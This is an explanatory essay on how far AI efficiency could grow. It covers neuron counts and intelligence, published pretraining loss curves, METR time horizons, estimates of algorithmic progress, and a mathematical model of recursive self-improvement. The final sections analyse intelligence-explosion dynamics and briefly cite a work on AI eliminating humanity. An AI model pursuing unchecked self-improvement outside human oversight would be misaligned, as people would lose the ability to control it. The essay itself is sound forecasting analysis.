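Brain size and neuron number also rise with body size, so some of the extra neurons may serve a larger body. In *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, Caspar, Gutiérrez-Ibáñez and colleagues (2025) calculated that body mass explains about 80% of the variation in forebrain neuron numbers among mammals and about 90% among primates. They knew of only one study that compared measured neuron counts with behaviour while accounting for the similarity of closely related species. In that study, birds with more neurons invented more new ways of feeding, but this ability was linked to both the total number of neurons and the number relative to body size.

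Within a species, the evidence is mixed. Guppies bred for larger brains performed better, but laboratory mice with more neurons did not. Neuron number is therefore a useful predictor when differences are large, especially among primates, but a poor one for small differences or particular skills.

### Brain size and intelligence in people

Brain scans can cover far more people than dissection can, but they measure volume rather than neuron count. In *Meta-analysis of Associations Between Human Brain Volume and Intelligence Differences* (2015), Pietschnig, Penke and colleagues combined 88 studies, with more than 8,000 people in total, and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ. Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues got the same figure in 2022 from 86 studies with more than 26,000 people. They tried many ways of choosing and combining the data, and most reasonable ones gave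 correlations in the mid-0.20s, with extremes of 0.10 and 0.37. Selective publication of positive results had probably inflated the average somewhat.

Nave, Jung and colleagues avoided this problem in *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?* (2019) by publishing their analysis plan beforehand. They used scans of 13,608 people from UK Biobank, a large health study, and adjusted for age, sex, height, social background and ancestry. Brain volume correlated at 0.19 with the ability to solve unfamiliar problems and at 0.12 with education.

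Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance explained, so brain volume accounts for about 6% of the variance in IQ in the meta-analyses and about 4% of the variance in problem-solving in the Biobank study. Size may not cause all of this share, because good health or certain genes could improve both brain growth and test scores. Volume is also an uncertain guide to neuron number. Among the five women's brains that Goriely examined, the second lightest had the most neurons and the second heaviest had the fewest.

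A correlation of 0.19 means that people whose brains are one standard deviation larger than average, or roughly 10% larger by volume, score about 3 IQ points higher on average. If each extra 10% of the average volume adds 3 points, doubling the brain adds about 30. If 3 points come from each 10% increase over the previous size, doubling adds about 20. The brains of living people rarely differ by more than a factor of two, so the two rules are almost impossible to tell apart and the data provide no basis for choosing between them. For a billion times the volume, the first rule gives a gain of about 30 billion points and the second about 650. Neither number is meaningful, because IQ scores only rank people against one another.

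### Why more neurons might help

Puzzles in intelligence tests often involve finding the missing shape in a pattern, which requires almost no stored knowledge, so it is not obvious why extra neurons would help. Astral Codex Ten's *Why Should Intelligence Be Related To Neuron Count?* rejects the idea that larger brains simply store more patterns, because someone who has practised thousands of such puzzles can still do worse than a gifted beginner.

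The essay's preferred explanation is based on superposition. With more neurons, concepts overlap less, so a person can search possible answers more accurately before losing track of the problem. A friend quoted in the essay adds that a network with more adjustable parts can represent more patterns, and that the spare ones give it more ways to reach a good solution. This may make learning faster as well as more accurate.

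This explanation is speculative for brains, although it resembles what Liu and colleagues found in artificial networks. It also suggests that adding neurons brings diminishing returns. If interference causes half of a brain's mistakes, adding neurons to reduce interference can at most halve the total.

The arrangement of connections matters too. Scientific American describes one scanning study that linked shorter paths between brain areas to higher IQ, and another, of only 29 people, that linked faster and more direct communication to better working memory. These direct connections require a lot of resources, so they are harder to maintain in larger brains.

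### What limits a larger brain

If each neuron connected to the same fraction of the others, a brain with a hundred times the neurons would need ten thousand times the connections. Real neurons don't grow nearly enough to make that many. Larger brains instead divide into more specialised areas, with many connections inside each area and few between them. The theoretical neurobiologist Mark Changizi regards this division as a way of coping with size rather than a sign of intelligence. The same arithmetic applies to artificial networks, so their designers also leave out most of the possible connections. An artificial connection is a number in memory rather than a physical fibre, but moving numbers between chips still takes time and energy.

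Distance also slows communication. At the same density, a brain with a billion times as many neurons as a human's would be a thousand times as wide, or about 150 metres. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at around 100 metres per second, so a signal would take a second and a half to cross it. A signal travels through an electrical or optical cable of that length in less than a millionth of a second. Delay therefore limits a machine much less, but it still matters, because a chip that performs a billion steps per second completes about 750 of them while the signal travels.

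Doubling the width of an axon, the long fibre that carries signals away from a neuron, doubles its energy use but makes signals only about 40% faster, according to Scientific American. By this rule, if a brain became twice as wide and signals still had to cross it in the same time, its longest axons would have to be twice as long and four times as wide, which would give each one 32 times the volume. The brain would have only eight times the volume, so a quarter as many of these axons would fit in the same share of it. Real brains are a compromise, with longer delays and more of their volume taken up by wiring. This limit largely doesn't apply to machines, because an optical fibre doesn't have to be thicker to carry a signal quickly over a longer distance.

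Neurons can't shrink much either. They produce electrical signals through ion channels, which are tiny valves in their membranes, but heat makes individual channels open at random. A thick axon has enough channels to average out the errors. The smallest axons in the brain probably send about six accidental signals per second, and slightly thinner ones would send more than a hundred. At a width of 150 to 200 nanometres, axons become too noisy to be useful. Transistors have a similar problem, and Scientific American expected single stray atoms to make them unpredictable at about 10 nanometres. Chipmakers have since reduced the problem by changing the transistor's shape and materials, whereas evolution can only modify existing cells.

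The human brain makes up 2% of the body's weight but uses 20% of its energy at rest, and a newborn's brain uses 65%. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* suggests that a limited energy supply keeps other apes from having more neurons, and that human ancestors somehow overcame this limit. Beren notes that no physical law prevents an animal from spending half its energy on its brain. Humans spend much less, which suggests that extra intelligence would have helped our ancestors survive no more than extra muscle, but this doesn't show how much smarter a larger brain would be. A machine's energy supply isn't limited by the food it can find, although its owners have to pay for electricity.

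Larger brains have one advantage in efficiency. When a signal could take more paths, it can carry more information, so neurons don't need to fire as often. In an idealised brain where the next signal is equally likely to come from any neuron, knowing which of 86 billion neurons fired provides about 36 bits of information. With a billion times as many neurons, it provides about 66 bits, which is less than double, and longer wires could easily cancel the gain.

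Heat also limits brain size, because doubling a brain's width multiplies its volume by eight but its surface area by only four. Blood carries heat away from the interior, though the vessels take up space. Engineers face the same geometry but can spread chips out and pump coolant between them.

### Longer training

A larger brain may also need a longer childhood. If brains follow the square law that Gros gives for training compute, one twice as large would need four times as much training. If an ordinary human brain takes 15 years to train, the larger one would take 60. Networks make much of their progress late in training, so a person with the larger brain might be less capable than other people for the first 40 or 50 years. Gros hypothesizes that this is why evolution did not produce larger human brains, but notes that energy may have been the real limit.

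Gros's estimate of a 60-year childhood is probably too high, because it counts all the extra compute as extra time. A brain twice the size does about twice as much computation per second, since its neurons work in parallel. Only the remaining factor of two has to come from longer experience, which makes the childhood 30 years.

It is also unclear whether scaling laws for artificial networks apply to brains. Beren calculated that someone who read day and night for 80 years would get through about 10 billion words, less than a hundredth of Chinchilla's training text. According to the published Chinchilla formula, even an infinitely large network trained on 10 billion tokens would have a loss of 2.34, considerably worse than Chinchilla's 1.94. People learn to write and reason from far less text, partly because they also see, act and choose what to learn next.

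A long training period is less of an obstacle for a machine. Developers can shorten it by using more chips, and they can copy a model once it is trained, whereas every human child has to start learning from the beginning.

### Chimpanzees and humans

Chimpanzees have about 28 billion neurons, according to *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?*, so humans have about three times as many. Yet humans have landed on the Moon, which takes far more ability than cracking nuts with stones, as chimpanzees do. The two lineages separated about six or seven million years ago, which left little time for a new kind of brain to evolve. The human brain also follows the same scaling rules as other primate brains. People who expect a great deal from larger artificial networks conclude that a modest increase in size can bring an enormous increase in ability. A billionfold increase equals almost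 nineteen successive triplings.

Gorillas are a small problem for this argument, since they have about 33 billion neurons and aren't clearly smarter than chimpanzees. The larger problem is that it took a civilisation to land on the Moon. Humans had brains of about the present size for well over 100,000 years before anyone farmed or wrote, so brain growth can't explain what they have achieved since. Language and accumulated culture can, because they let each generation build on what earlier ones learned. The neuroscientists Dicke and Roth, quoted on Slate Star Codex, call language an "additional intelligence amplifier".

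In a simple model, each generation discovers one unit of knowledge and passes on a fixed share of everything it knows. If that share is half, the total approaches two units; at 90% it approaches ten, and at 99%, a hundred. A species that is only slightly better at teaching and learning can therefore end up knowing far more, even if its members are no better at making discoveries.

Culture doesn't explain the whole difference between humans and chimpanzees, because chimpanzees raised among people still don't acquire full human language. Something about the human brain makes such language possible, and extra neurons may well be part of it. But the two brains also differ in other aspects of their development and anatomy, so comparing the two species can't separate the effects of size from those of wiring.

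If extra neurons helped mainly by making culture possible, each further tripling may not bring the same gain. Language models already learn from the written record of human culture, so making them larger doesn't give them that advantage again. But they can pass on what they have learned without loss, because a network can be copied exactly.

### What larger minds might do

In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram imagines what might come after language. A human language has roughly 30,000 common words, and he suggests that a larger brain might handle millions of concepts. It could say in one word what now takes a phrase, follow more deeply nested sentences and build longer chains of abstract ideas. It might also control machines with too many moving parts for a human, such as a four-rotor drone without its automatic stabiliser.

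Communication becomes more efficient as vocabulary grows, but much more slowly than the vocabulary itself. A word chosen from 30,000 equally likely words conveys about 15 bits, and one chosen from a billion times as many conveys about 45. Messages could be a third as long, but the words would take far longer to learn.

Wolfram also expects a limit that no brain can overcome. Some processes are computationally irreducible, which means that the only general way to predict them is to work through every step. Brains succeed by finding exceptions, where a regularity lets them skip ahead. A larger brain could find and use more of these regularities, but it would still have to do the full calculation for the remaining problems. Nobody knows how many useful regularities humans have missed, so this argument doesn't establish how much a larger mind would gain.

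Comparisons between animal species can't answer that question either. Even the range from honeybees, which have about a million neurons, to humans covers only about five factors of ten, and a billionfold increase would add nine more. These comparisons also rank abilities without measuring them in a common unit. They support the view that more neurons help over a range of a few factors of ten, but they can't show whether a human gets more thought out of each neuron than a monkey does.

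## How fast frontier models have improved and what drove it

Late in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published the pretraining losses of models they had trained over several years. Laboratories rarely share these figures, so outsiders had judged frontier models, the most capable of their time, mainly by test scores. The period of fastest progress differs between the two measures. Both companies plotted loss against time rather than compute, so readers can't tell from the curves alone whether newer models use compute more efficiently.

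### The published loss curves

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, released the company's figures in November. Pachocki (2026) argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that modern AI's many techniques mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. This view is close to Branwen's strong scaling hypothesis and explains why Pachocki wanted laboratories to track how good their predictors are.

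He gave the losses as log-perplexity, another name for the same quantity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate" as the next token. The log-perplexity is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over every token in the test text. A probability of 50% contributes 0.69 to the average, and one of 10% contributes 2.30.

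OpenAI tested the models on a fixed sample of its own code, which it had kept out of training. Log-perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a recent model with major results in mathematics. The geometric average of the probabilities they gave to the correct token therefore rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. Better predictions also allow text to be compressed further, so a million tokens of this code would fit into about 179 kilobytes with GPT-3.5's predictions and about 137 with the newest model's.

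A 23% smaller file gives little sign that a chatbot has become a system that does research mathematics. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Researchers found it hard to predict ability from loss in small experiments, and it remains hard at the frontier.

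Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who had led OpenAI's 2020 scaling-law study, replied for the company in December. His article, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), added Anthropic's own loss curve, which also falls over time. In *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the article, oaoage points out that each company tested its models on its own code, so readers can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their heights.

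Because the test text stays the same, such a series is good evidence about whether one company's pretraining is still improving. It contradicts the common belief of 2024 and 2025 that pretraining had stopped yielding gains. It is much weaker evidence about efficiency, and Raschka asks for the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4.5 and the later GPT-5.5 have similar losses. The chart would look the same whether GPT-5.5 reached that loss with a tenth of the compute, which would make OpenAI's pretraining ten times as efficient, or with the same compute, which would mean no gain.

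### The break in early 2026

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, looked for a change of pace in OpenAI's data. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the figures for 13 models, with the lines meeting at a break in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, seven times as fast. The fitted lines give a total fall of about 0.07 in the little over three years before the break and about 0.12 in the nine months after it.

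Thirteen models are too few to determine two slopes very precisely. METR later put the ratio between four and ten, depending on how one fits the trend, according to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026).

Any acceleration is surprising, because scaling laws predict a slowdown. If a company multiplies its compute by the same factor every year, its reducible loss falls by a constant percentage, so each year's drop is smaller than the last. On the published Chinchilla fit, quadrupling compute removes 19% of the reducible loss. If a company quadrupled its compute every year, a reducible loss of 0.40 would fall by 0.077 in the first year and 0.062 in the second.

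How much had to change depends on the irreducible loss of OpenAI's code, which is unknown. Suppose the loss fell from 0.90 to 0.78, roughly what the steeper line gives for nine months, and that the Chinchilla exponent applies. The fall is then equivalent to about ten times the compute if the irreducible loss is 0.5, and nearly 400 times if it is 0.7. A company could plausibly get a factor of ten from one large, overdue training run, but a factor of 400 would almost certainly also require much better methods.

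Part of the contrast could come from the measurement. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer cut the same code into 5% fewer tokens, each token would carry more information, and the loss of an equally good model would rise from 0.86 to about 0.905. That increase would hide two years of progress at the earlier rate and make the years before 2026 look too flat, but it couldn't produce the steep fall that followed.

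Mowshowitz also reports that Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small. Ord also objects that recent models train on more code, so a test on code exaggerates their general improvement. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* provides some evidence against this last objection. It found that openly available models' losses on web text, on code and on a miscellaneous collection correlated strongly.

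In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) offers the most detailed alternative to a real change of pace, arguing that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining and then released the accumulated improvements all at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model code-named Spud, which dates from about March 2026, close to METR's break, as the product of two years of research coming to fruition together. Once OpenAI had solved the technical problems, it could also use the computing capacity it had built up in the meantime. By gw's estimate, five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2, enough time for another very large training run, which outsiders think takes three or four months.

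gw doesn't claim that this is definitely what happened, but calls it the null hypothesis that other explanations have to beat, and faults METR for leaving it out. On this account, the best estimate of the underlying pace is the average over the whole period, about 0.05 a year. That is twice the rate before the break and a third of the rate after it. The account also makes a prediction, which is that the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

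Anthropic's curve partly supports this explanation. According to Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. METR attributes part of the difference to the years before, when OpenAI's loss was fairly flat and Anthropic's kept falling. This fits gw's account, because a company that never stalled has less to catch up on and should show a smaller change. But the account doesn't explain why Anthropic's loss started falling faster at all.

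### What loss leaves out

Pretraining loss describes a model before reinforcement learning, so it can't register anything the model learns there. Kaplan regards this as a serious gap. He illustrates it with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single number. Oaoage lists these values for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
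|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 predicted text almost equally well, but o3 scored 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Better prediction helped too, since GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either model and scored 10 points more than GPT-4o, but it was still 12 points behind o3. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses and scored 130, 133 and 140.

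GPT-5.2 had nearly the same pretraining loss as GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. Mowshowitz concludes from this that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training and the move to reasoning models. The exception was GPT-4.5, which was simply a larger model.

Ivanov estimated how much openly available models have improved in ways that pretraining loss doesn't capture. He predicted the index scores of 19 reasoning models, released from January 2025 to July 2026 and ranging from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, from their pretraining loss and release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best openly available models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about half of the improvement happened without any change in loss.

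The release date in this calculation stands for everything that changed over time, including reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and training on the outputs of stronger models, so Ivanov can't separate these causes. He also cautions that the result may not apply to the leading closed models. Loss can also make a model look less capable than it is. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never writes the letter Z may be as capable as any other, but its perplexity is infinite because it gives zero probability to words that do occur.

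METR found the reverse problem when it compared OpenAI's loss with test results. The loss fell sharply below its earlier trend in early 2026, but neither the Epoch index nor METR's own capability index shows a matching change. In a research note of 5 December, described by Techkoll, METR proposed that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens. A model that makes better use of a long chain of reasoning scores higher even if it predicts text no better. OpenAI may have improved this skill most before 2026 and prediction most afterwards, so that overall capability rose fairly steadily. METR presents this as a possible explanation, and it reviews research notes less thoroughly than its reports.

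If METR is right, the steady rise in test scores mixes two kinds of gain that affect efficiency differently. When a network of the same size predicts better, each token becomes more useful and takes no more compute to generate. A longer chain of reasoning uses more compute for each answer, so it can raise capability while lowering efficiency.

### Test scores and task length

The rate at which the best models improved on the Epoch index roughly doubled in 2024, well before the break in OpenAI's loss. Epoch AI connects this with the arrival of reasoning models. Within a few months, developers began to use more reinforcement learning, and models began to write out their reasoning and use more compute on each answer. A separate index based on WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems, showed no acceleration. In that test, a model has only five attempts to submit working code and can't use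 outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such restricted conditions.

By late 2026, Epoch's estimate of the frontier trend was 16.6 index points a year, a figure Ivanov uses for comparison. At that rate, the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 correspond to about 16 months, if Anthropic's version of the index has a similar scale. But as with IQ, the size of a point depends on the statistical model behind the index, so one can't convert 30 points into a multiple of intelligence, let alone into useful work per operation.

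Anthropic's models have recently improved even faster. METR fitted a slope of 27 to 29 points a year to Anthropic's version of the index. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew that index in several ways. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) summarises METR's finding as a roughly twofold speed-up with no speed-up in the growth of training compute. METR guesses that AI help with research was the main cause.

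This would be good evidence that Anthropic learned to use its compute better, but others read the same data differently. dprkay suspects a sudden jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model family larger than its earlier ones. With a jump included, the slope afterwards is only 1.63 times the earlier one. A recent entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) observes that OpenAI's rate of progress doubled once, in 2024, and Anthropic's once, in late 2025. Anthropic may have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. If each company gets only one such doubling, it would be a mistake to extrapolate a series of them.

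METR's best-known measure uses a more natural unit, human working time. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with one of the researchers, introduces the method with METR's estimate of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic has since released several stronger models.

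*METR Time Horizons*, an article from early 2026, reports that METR revised its estimate of how fast time horizons grow. METR originally found that they doubled every seven months, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. For models released from 2024 on, they doubled about every three and a half months, which is more than tenfold growth a year. METR had noticed signs of the faster pace in its first study but had only six data points to support it.

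If that pace continued, a model released a year after Opus 4.5 would have a time horizon of about 52 hours, more than a working week. Measuring a horizon that long is difficult because it requires finding people who will spend days on each task. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warns that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

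The trend is more certain than the individual time horizons. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data because METR treats the average time of successful human attempts as exact. For tasks with few human attempts or no successful ones, METR has to rely on a rough estimate. Allowing for these uncertainties changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the variation in speed between human workers could move any horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizon for Opus 4.5 could then be anywhere from 2 to 11 hours.

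An error that multiplies all the horizons by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged, which explains why the trend is so stable. An error that grows with the length of the task would change the doubling time. If METR's more skilled workers did the harder tasks, those tasks would seem shorter than they are for a typical professional, and the true growth would be faster than METR's estimate. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more of METR's data.

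Time horizons come closer than any other frontier record to billionfold growth. A billionfold increase requires about thirty doublings, which would take less than nine years at three and a half months each. It would extend Opus 4.5's horizon to about 2.4 million years of full-time work. The measure would lose its meaning long before then, because no one could check it against human performance. It also measures only capability, not how much compute a model needs for the task.

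### Bigger runs and better methods

A model can improve because its developers used more compute to train it or because they used compute more efficiently. Researchers combine the two in effective compute, which is the number of operations multiplied by an efficiency factor. If a company uses ten times as many operations, and its new method needs a third as many to reach the same performance, its effective compute has risen 30-fold.

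The usual estimate of the efficiency factor comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI. They collected more than 200 published language model results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text, and fitted a scaling law in which the same compute counts as more effective compute in later years. They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months. That is a fall to about a third each year, the figure Ord used in his argument about the inefficiency of scaling.

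The interval around that estimate runs from 2 to 22 months, which corresponds to efficiency gains of between 64-fold and 1.5-fold a year. The data are whatever results researchers happened to publish, using different networks, texts and amounts of compute. Larger runs and better methods became common at the same time, so it is hard to tell statistically which of them lowered the loss.

OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about 70 times as much compute as GPT-3 and released it about 34 months later. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, methods became 19 times as efficient in that time, so effective compute grew about 1,300-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the added compute accounts for about three fifths of this growth and better methods for two fifths. Across the full interval of halving times, the share from added compute could be anywhere between a quarter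 and four fifths.

A controlled experiment avoids some of these problems. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a publicly known training recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained networks on many combinations of the two. Using the 2019 recipe on 2025 text, for instance, shows how much the text alone contributes. They could not compare the networks by loss because the training texts differed, so they used average scores on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice.

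With 10¹⁹ operations of training compute, the newer text made training 12.0 times as efficient, and the newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two effects hardly depended on each other, and a model that added them explained 88% of the variation in test scores. Together they made training about 44 times as efficient in six years, which is equivalent to halving the compute needed for the same performance every 13 months.

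Training text became more plentiful and better selected. The 2019 collection, OpenWebText, contained about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. By 2025, public collections drew on the whole internet, and their makers trained classifiers to pick out the pages most likely to improve a model. A network trained on less spam and more explanation learns more from each operation, even if its neurons and learning rule stay the same.

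Patel and Han doubt that the proportions hold for large models. Their biggest training budget was about a thirty-thousandth of GPT-3's. A small network has little capacity, so the quality of its training text matters a great deal, while a large one can absorb mediocre text along with good text. Strict selection also leaves less text, so a large model would have to train on it dozens of times, which works less well than using a bigger collection of lower average quality. Developers of frontier models need large quantities of text because they already train on up to 100 times as much as the Chinchilla balance recommends.

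The experiment also undervalues new designs, because it measures only how much compute they save in a small run. Many of them are meant to make large runs possible, by keeping signals stable across many layers, reducing the memory a network needs, or letting a very large number of chips work together. The problems they solve barely arise in a run of 10¹⁹ operations, so the designs seem to bring almost no benefit there.

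### Gains that grow with scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues investigated why small experiments find so little progress in design. They took Ho's results to imply a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. By removing important innovations one at a time from small networks, they could account for less than a factor of ten. Other innovations from the literature added less than another factor of ten, which left most of the gain unexplained.

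They found much of the rest by training networks of different sizes. Transformers had a steeper scaling curve than LSTMs, the type of network common before them, so their advantage grows with scale. Suppose the reducible loss falls as compute to the power −0.140 for the old design and −0.154 for the new one, which is 10% steeper. To match the new design, the old one needs compute proportional to the new one's compute to the power 1.1. Each billionfold increase in the new design's compute therefore makes its advantage about eight times larger.

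With such effects included, Gundlach and colleagues could explain a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the change to transformers. They found that many other innovations made little difference to the slope, in line with Hestness's earlier finding that better designs usually lower the curve without making it steeper. The large gain therefore appears only at training scales that the old networks could hardly have used, and progress for small models has been much slower than the eight-month figure suggests.

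*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates the same effect with the mixture of experts, a design in which a small component sends each token to a few of many sub-networks and leaves the rest idle. Davidson's invented figures give the design a 1.1-fold advantage in a run of 10²⁰ operations and a fourfold advantage at 10²⁵. He thinks the effect matters less for companies' internal figures, because companies probably compare methods every few months, and compute grows too little in that time to distort the result much.

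The mixture of experts is also the closest thing to an efficiency gain from adding neurons. Developers can add parameters in the form of new sub-networks while each token uses about as much compute as before. Under the quanta model, an efficient large network would use only the parameters each token needs, and this design does that. The gain still depends on how well the network routes each token to the right sub-networks.

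### Thirty halvings

A billionfold gain in compute efficiency takes about thirty halvings of the compute needed for a fixed result. At the central estimate of Ho and colleagues, that is 240 months, or 20 years. The other estimates give very different dates:

| Basis of the estimate | Time per halving | Time to a billionfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, fast end | 2 months | 5 years |
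| Ho and colleagues, central | 8 months | 20 years |
| Patel and Han, data and design together | 13 months | 33 years |
| Ho and colleagues, slow end | 22 months | 55 years |
| Patel and Han, design alone | 38 months | 95 years |

All of these assume that the trend continues, but for some fixed results it can't. A billionth of GPT-3's training compute is about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations. With the Chinchilla balance of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a network of about 1.6 million parameters on about 32 million tokens. At the common 16 bits per parameter, the network would take up about 3 megabytes, roughly as much as one photograph, compared with 350 gigabytes for GPT-3. No training method could fit all of GPT-3's factual knowledge into a network that small.

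The gain could be larger for a result far beyond GPT-3. If old methods would need an impossibly large amount of compute to reach some level of ability and new methods need a feasible amount, the ratio between the two might be a billion or more. But nobody would ever do the old run, so the figure would depend on extrapolating the old scaling curve. If that curve levels off above the required loss, old methods would never reach it, and the ratio is infinite and no longer measures progress.

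More efficient training also makes thinking more efficient, but by a smaller factor. If a better method needs a billionth of the training compute for the same result, the model would have about 1/32,000 of the parameters under the Chinchilla balance, and thinking would take about 1/32,000 of the compute per token. To reach a billionfold gain, other improvements, such as idle sub-networks or shorter chains of reasoning, would have to provide the remaining factor of about 32,000.

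In this calculation, the more efficient network is far smaller than the one it replaces. Better text, designs and training procedures allow fewer neurons and connections to do the same work. Developers usually use the savings to build larger and more capable models, so size and efficiency have increased together in practice.

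## Whether gains can feed further gains

Extending a past trend to a billionfold gain assumes that each halving of the compute needed for a fixed result takes as long as the one before. The halvings could come faster if AI systems did the research. A more efficient system does more research on the same chips, and that research could make it even more efficient.

### From Good to Yudkowsky

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good pointed out that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine that surpassed people at all such work could design better machines. He wrote that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that this doesn't require a program that rewrites its own code. People, AI agents, automated tests and data centres can form a feedback loop, provided that each round of improvement makes the next more productive.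 Even if AI does a growing share of research, that doesn't by itself show that such a loop exists.

Good skipped a step when he wrote "unquestionably", because a better designer may also face harder design problems. The central question of Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) is how much new cognitive ability a mind gains by reinvesting the ability it has. Yudkowsky drew partly on human evolution, arguing that the returns can't have been diminishing steeply because natural selection kept favouring larger and better brains for millions of years. But selection rewards surviving offspring rather than research, and brains grew only about fourfold.

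### Thirty doublings with feedback

A simple model shows what the answer depends on. Let A be the efficiency of an AI system and X the total research done so far, and suppose that

A ∝ X^r

The exponent *r*, the return to research, is the number of times efficiency doubles when total research doubles once. Suppose also that AI does all the research using a fixed stock of chips, so research speed is proportional to A.

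Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but the system doing it works twice as fast. The time for each doubling therefore changes by a factor of

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

With *r* = 1.2, each doubling takes 1.78 times as much research as the last, which a system twice as fast finishes in 0.89 times the time. With *r* = 0.7, each doubling takes 2.69 times as much research and 1.35 times as long. If the first doubling takes a year, a billionfold gain works out as follows:

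| Return to research (*r*) | Each doubling, compared with the last | All 30 doublings | The thirtieth alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 21,000 years | 5,500 years |
| 0.9 | 1.08 times as long | 113 years | 9 years |
| 1 | equally long | 30 years | 1 year |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 9 years | 13 days |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 3.4 years | 23 minutes |

Small differences in *r* near 1 greatly change how long a billionfold gain would take. An estimate of "1, give or take 0.2" is compatible with both a decade or less and many centuries.

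Feedback can still speed up progress when the return is below 1, because companies also keep adding chips and staff. If these outside inputs grow at a steady rate, the feedback eventually multiplies the pace of progress by 1/(1 − *r*), which is 3.3 for *r* = 0.7. For example, if outside inputs triple every year, thirty doublings take about 27 years without feedback and 8 years with it. But progress then settles at the faster pace instead of continuing to accelerate, and it fades if the outside inputs stop growing.

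### Why the return to research has to change

If *r* stayed at 1.2, all the doublings after the thirtieth would take about another three and a half months in total, and efficiency would become infinite. No real system can do that, so any return above 1 must eventually fall. The 23-minute doubling in the table is already absurd, because researchers have to train and test a new model before it can contribute to the next one.

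Returns can fall well before any physical limit. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) give the example of a kernel, a small program that carries out a basic calculation on a chip. If the kernel already uses half of the chip's capacity, research can at most double its speed. They also consider a system with two necessary parts, of which AI can improve only one. If the parts use equal amounts of compute and AI makes one a thousand times as efficient, the whole system becomes only about twice as efficient. Progress then stalls until someone improves the other part. They call the result a "growth spurt".

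A spurt can be large and still fall far short of a billionfold gain. Suppose the first ten doublings follow the pattern for *r* = 1.2, starting with a doubling that takes a year, and each later doubling takes 1.35 times as long as the one before. Efficiency rises a thousandfold in about six years and another thousandfold in the next 25, but the last thousandfold takes about 500 years. Toby Ord made a similar point in his essay for Forethought, comparing self-improvement to an escalator that AI might ride up some number of floors before it tops out.

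The return could also rise for a while, since a new kind of learning algorithm might make many easy improvements possible at once, and a trend fitted to past methods cannot rule that out.

### Estimates of the return to research

Economists estimate *r* by comparing how fast a technology improved with how fast research on it grew. If both rates were steady, *r* is the first divided by the second.

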